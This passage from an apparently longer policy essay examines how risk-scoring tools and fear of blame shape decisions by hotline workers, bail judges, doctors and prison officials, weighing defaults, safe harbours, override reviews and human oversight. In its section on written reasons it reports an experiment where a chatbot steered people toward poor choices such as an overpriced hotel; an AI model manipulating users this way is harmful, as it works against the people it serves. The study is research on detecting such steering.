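Suppose a county labels families with scores of 18 or more as high risk. After hearing the call, the hotline worker estimates the chance of harm at 3% for some of these families and 20% for the others. If a needless visit is a loss of 1 unit and a missed harm is a loss of 9, visiting a 3% family loses 0.7 units on average, and visiting a 20% family gains 1. As in the earlier worked example, her threshold for visiting is 5% without a label and 2% with one, so the label makes her visit all of these families. But the label also gives her information, so assume that without it she would overlook one in ten of the 20% families.

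| | 100 families scoring 18 | 100 families scoring 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Families she puts at 3% | 60 | 10 |
| Families she puts at 20% | 40 | 90 |
| Loss from needless visits if the county uses the label | 42 | 7 |
| Loss from overlooked families if it does not | 4 | 9 |

The label does far more harm than good at a score of 18 and slightly more good than harm at 20, so the county should use it only for the highest scores. If the worker could override the label without penalty, she would skip the 3% families despite it, and the county could label both groups.

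McLaughlin and Spiess use a more abstract example. The tool and the decision-maker each have one number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and harm follows if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1 unit and overriding carries no penalty, the tool should recommend caution whenever its number is above 1/2. But if the penalty for overriding is so heavy that the decision-maker always obeys a recommendation to be cautious, the best cut-off is higher. With a cut-off of m, the expected loss is ½(1 − m)² + ¼m², which is lowest when m is 2/3. The tool should then recommend caution in the top third of cases instead of the top half.

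The general proof covers only small penalties. It also assumes that, given the facts available to both the tool and the decision-maker, the information that only the tool has is unrelated to the information that only the decision-maker has. The result can reverse in unusual cases.

They also consider a tool that can answer "don't know". If this answer carries no penalty, a well-designed tool of this kind leads to decisions at least as good as those of the person alone or the tool alone. A tool that displays scores could similarly hide the middling ones. This loses information, but middling scores contain the least, and Allegheny's screeners already tend to disregard scores of about 10 to 14. Hiding a score might not remove the fear, though, if the county still stores it and an inquiry could find it later.

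*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a more selective system for predicting what defendants will do before trial. A person makes a prediction first, and the system shows the algorithm's risk assessment only if it is likely to improve that prediction. In the data behind the system, the algorithm was more accurate than the person in only about a third of cases, so there was often little reason to show it. In a real office, however, staff would soon learn that the system shows a score when it rates their prediction as likely to be wrong. Ignoring that score could look even worse than ignoring one shown in every case.

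An agency could also print the tool's error rate beside the score. Prison officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. According to Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, only 18% of the inmates it classes as high risk do so, but officials disagree with it just 3.2% of the time. The screen does not show the 18%, so many officials probably don't know it. (The 3.2% covers all ratings, and agreeing with a low one may usually be right.)

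Mock jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate, so publishing error rates might reduce the penalty for overriding a tool, though it might not improve decisions. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a risk score to members of the public. Most made people's predictions more accurate, but none led people to rely on the score more when it was performing well and less when it was not.

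### Cover for lenient decisions

Before Kentucky's judges set bail, a court officer scored the defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist mostly about criminal history. The officer could then tell the judge over the phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges demand no money from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The scoring stayed the same, and a judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

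Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Relative to high-risk defendants, decisions to demand no money rose by about 50% for all other defendants and by about 40% for those just below the cut-off. But the law also required officers to report the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase near the cut-off to the recommendation itself.

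A second check used defendants who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points in this group too.

Albright argues that judges have less to lose by releasing someone if lawmakers recommended it. "Some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature," Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*. Albright also cites reports of New York judges announcing in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The data cannot rule out another explanation, that some Kentucky judges thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes. Another summary of Albright's paper is more cautious and attributes the results to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

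The reform had less effect on the number of people in jail. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Green and Chen add that judges in the two states often overrode recommendations to release and relied on the tools less over time. The findings are compatible, since judges can demand money less often for a year or two without the jail population changing much. But they suggest that giving judges cover for lenient decisions does not guarantee that the leniency will last.

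All this concerns judges, whose mistakes differ from a hotline worker's. But a default of closing low-scoring reports, such as Allegheny's low-risk protocol, should similarly protect the worker from blame for leaving a family alone. It would be most useful where staff investigate many families at very low risk, as they did in Douglas County before the tool.

The danger is that some low scores are wrong. Suppose a county receives 1,000 low-scoring reports, and 10 of the children are in danger. Count each needless visit as 1 unit of harm and each child left in danger as 9. Closing every report then avoids 990 units and leaves 90, so on average it is an excellent rule. But suppose callers describe something alarming about four of the ten children. If the worker closes those reports too because the default protects her, she fails to prevent 36 of the 90 units, which four visits would have avoided.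 The county therefore has to make it easy for workers to investigate despite a low score, and make clear that the default does not excuse ignoring an alarming call.

The highest risk score at which a tool recommends leniency, and so protects the decision-maker from blame, is a choice about values, not statistics. Kentucky's recommendation applied to about 90% of cases, although judges had been lenient in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have applied to scores below 4, not below 14. Lawmakers could set the cut-off that high because they were prepared to take responsibility for the result. If a child protection agency dismissed a worker for following its default recommendation, the default would no longer protect other workers from blame.

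### Judging the case before seeing the score

If a professional records her own judgment first, the tool cannot shape her first impression. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who each judged three imaginary defendants. They read seven witness statements that all supported the same conclusion, and they received an incorrect assessment from a supposed AI system. People who saw the assessment first made less accurate judgments than people who had to commit to a judgment before seeing it.

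Experts also rely less on a tool when they record their own judgments first, though they may rely on it too little. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI tool's answers from the start, and others saw them after recording their own. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer than the others. But the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its answers from the start did slightly better overall, even though they copied more of its mistakes. The order made little difference for life-threatening findings.

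Studies disagree about whether doctors should see an AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, doctors made the most accurate diagnoses and were better at telling good advice from bad when the advice came after their own first diagnosis. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no clear difference between the two orders in a trial with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the doctor did and 75% without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors did 8.9 points better when the AI went first. However, when the AI went second, the doctors' answers seem to have influenced its supposedly independent opinion, which would make it a poorer check on their mistakes.

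Showing the risk score first can do the most harm when the professional has information that the tool doesn't use. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They benefited less from the history when they also saw the AI's prediction. Some reduction was reasonable, because the AI had made the image itself more informative, but the actual reduction was about 2.6 times what the researchers' model of rational judgment would justify. A hotline worker who saw the score first might likewise pay less attention to what the caller tells her, which Allegheny's and Douglas County's tools leave out.

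Nobody in these experiments risked a lawsuit or dismissal, so they show that judging a case before seeing the tool's output can reduce overreliance, but not that it reduces self-protection. Its effect on fear of blame would depend on the record it leaves. Mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan once before seeing the AI's flag. A social worker may expect harsher treatment if her file shows that she decided to close a report, saw a score of 19 and closed it anyway. But the same records would let managers see defensive decisions that they now miss. If workers often switch from "close" to "investigate" after a high score without changing their estimate of the risk, the agency has good reason to suspect that they are protecting themselves.

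The evidence for making people write down their reasons is weaker. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people used a chatbot that steered them towards poor choices, such as an overpriced hotel. People followed its steering 72% of the time without a warning, 54% with a warning they could dismiss, and 63% when they had to write a reply to the warning. Requiring a reply was not clearly better than giving no warning. The paper also cites Vejandla and colleagues (2026), who found that prompts to think harder did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on decisions about mental health emergencies. A shopping task is very different from child protection, but agencies that require a form for every override should not assume that the form makes staff think more carefully.

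### Reviewing more than overrides

If managers review only overrides, staff learn to avoid attention by agreeing with the tool. Allegheny's monthly discussions of overrides seem to have had that effect on some screeners. Managers could instead review a random sample of all decisions and judge the reasoning before learning what happened to the family. A worker who described a family as safe but investigated because of the score would then have as much to explain as one who overrode the score.

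Reviews should also include needless interventions, which nobody will notice unless they look for them. As Munro points out, an agency that removes a child because of a prediction never tests that prediction.

In the worked example, ordinary blame for missed harms cuts the worker's threshold from 10% to 5%. If her manager also criticised every needless visit, and she gave that criticism a weight of about 1.1 units, her threshold would return to 10%. After a high rating, when she fears far more blame for a missed harm, the criticism would need a weight of about 4.4 units to have the same effect.

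Criticising a worker for individual needless visits would be unfair. If the threshold for visiting is a 10% risk, she is right to visit a family at 12%, but about 88 out of 100 such visits will turn out to have been needless. Fear of this criticism could also lead her to avoid difficult cases or pass them to colleagues. A manager can more fairly review many similar decisions and ask whether she visits too many families of that kind.

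Encouraging overrides also has a drawback, because many overrides are mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. If social workers are similar, an agency that only made overriding easier would have fewer defensive decisions but more mistakes. Telling each worker which of her overrides turned out well would work better. Hotline workers rarely receive this information, and without it they can hardly learn when to trust their own judgment over the tool.

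Munro's broader remedy is a just culture, in which staff report errors and colleagues study the causes without automatically blaming whoever made them. Someone who was reckless or hid a mistake would still answer for it. The argument, which follows from Munro's account of how inquiries produce rules, is that workers who expect punishment for any bad outcome hide their doubts, so the agency cannot learn from them. In the worked example, a just culture that reduced blame to 2 units, whatever the rating, would put the worker's threshold at about 8.3% for every family. The tool could still change her mind about the risk, but citing its rating would not reduce her blame.

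Direct evidence is limited. Artinger and colleagues' two studies of managers fit the argument, but neither tracked an organisation as it changed how it responded to errors.

The promise is also hard for an agency to keep because ministers and newspapers do not have to follow its policy, as the case of Haringey's director of children's services showed. Workers who remember such a case may go on protecting themselves long after their own managers have stopped looking for someone to blame.

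### Legal protection for following a tool

A safe harbour rule protects professionals from liability if they meet a stated condition. A proposal in Oregon would have created one for doctors who follow clinical guidelines, and lawmakers could do the same for doctors who follow an approved risk tool.

In the worked example, suppose the professional is a doctor deciding whether to order a test, and the ordinary blame of 10 units comes entirely from the threat of a lawsuit. When the tool rates a patient as low risk, a safe harbour would let the doctor skip the test without fear of being sued. Her threshold would return from 5% to 10%, the level society wants. When the tool rates a patient as high risk, the safe harbour would protect the doctor only if she ordered the test, so her threshold would stay at 5% and she would keep ordering defensive tests for those patients.

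A safe harbour is more dangerous when the tool's advice could itself injure the patient. In the earlier example, the doctor's own plan was half as likely to harm her patient as the AI system's advice. She had an 8% chance of losing a lawsuit if she accepted the advice and a 6% chance if she rejected it, so the law gave her a small reason to do what was best for the patient. A safe harbour for accepting the advice would cut the 8% to zero and leave the 6% unchanged, which would give her a legal reason to choose the treatment that is twice as likely to harm her patient.

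Lawmakers could avoid rewarding doctors for agreeing with a risk tool by protecting a careful process instead of a particular choice. A doctor would be protected if she had examined the patient, considered the tool's output and recorded a sensible reason for her decision, whether or not she followed the tool. But a court would still have to decide what counts as a sensible reason, and doctors may still fear that decision. The rule could also lead them to paste the same paragraph into every file.

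A broader reduction in liability would protect professionals whether or not they followed the tool. American military doctors provided somewhat less care to patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm, and their immunity did not depend on following a recommendation. The objection is that injured patients would lose a way to get compensation, unless a public scheme paid them instead.

### Requiring a human to oversee the tool

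Laws and official guidance often deal with the risk of a faulty algorithm by requiring a person to check it. Agudo and colleagues, drawing partly on Green (2022), explain that this person needs the skill, time and motivation to question the system, and has to be able to disagree with it.

A worker who expects to be punished for disagreeing with a risk tool may approve a recommendation she thinks is wrong. The agency, meanwhile, keeps using the tool, believing she would catch its mistakes. If the case ends badly, the agency can point out that a human made the final decision. If the penalty for an override is large enough, the agency gets very little of the judgment it pays her for.

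The design of the job can make defensive use worse. Agudo and colleagues describe a typical system, modelled on RisCanvi, in which the official sees the computer's assessment and then presses one button to confirm it or another to change it, so she never has to form her own view. Asking for her view before showing her the computer's assessment would at least give the agency two assessments to compare.

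Oversight sometimes works. When a software fault made some families' scores too low, Allegheny's staff still investigated many of them. The staff had other information, and they needed no special approval to investigate despite a low score. An oversight rule is more likely to work under those conditions than when the overseer has only the information the tool uses and must justify every disagreement.

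An agency could put deliberately wrong scores into realistic training cases to test whether staff catch them. If staff caught fewer when they believed managers were counting their overrides, the agency would know that fear was weakening this check on the tool.
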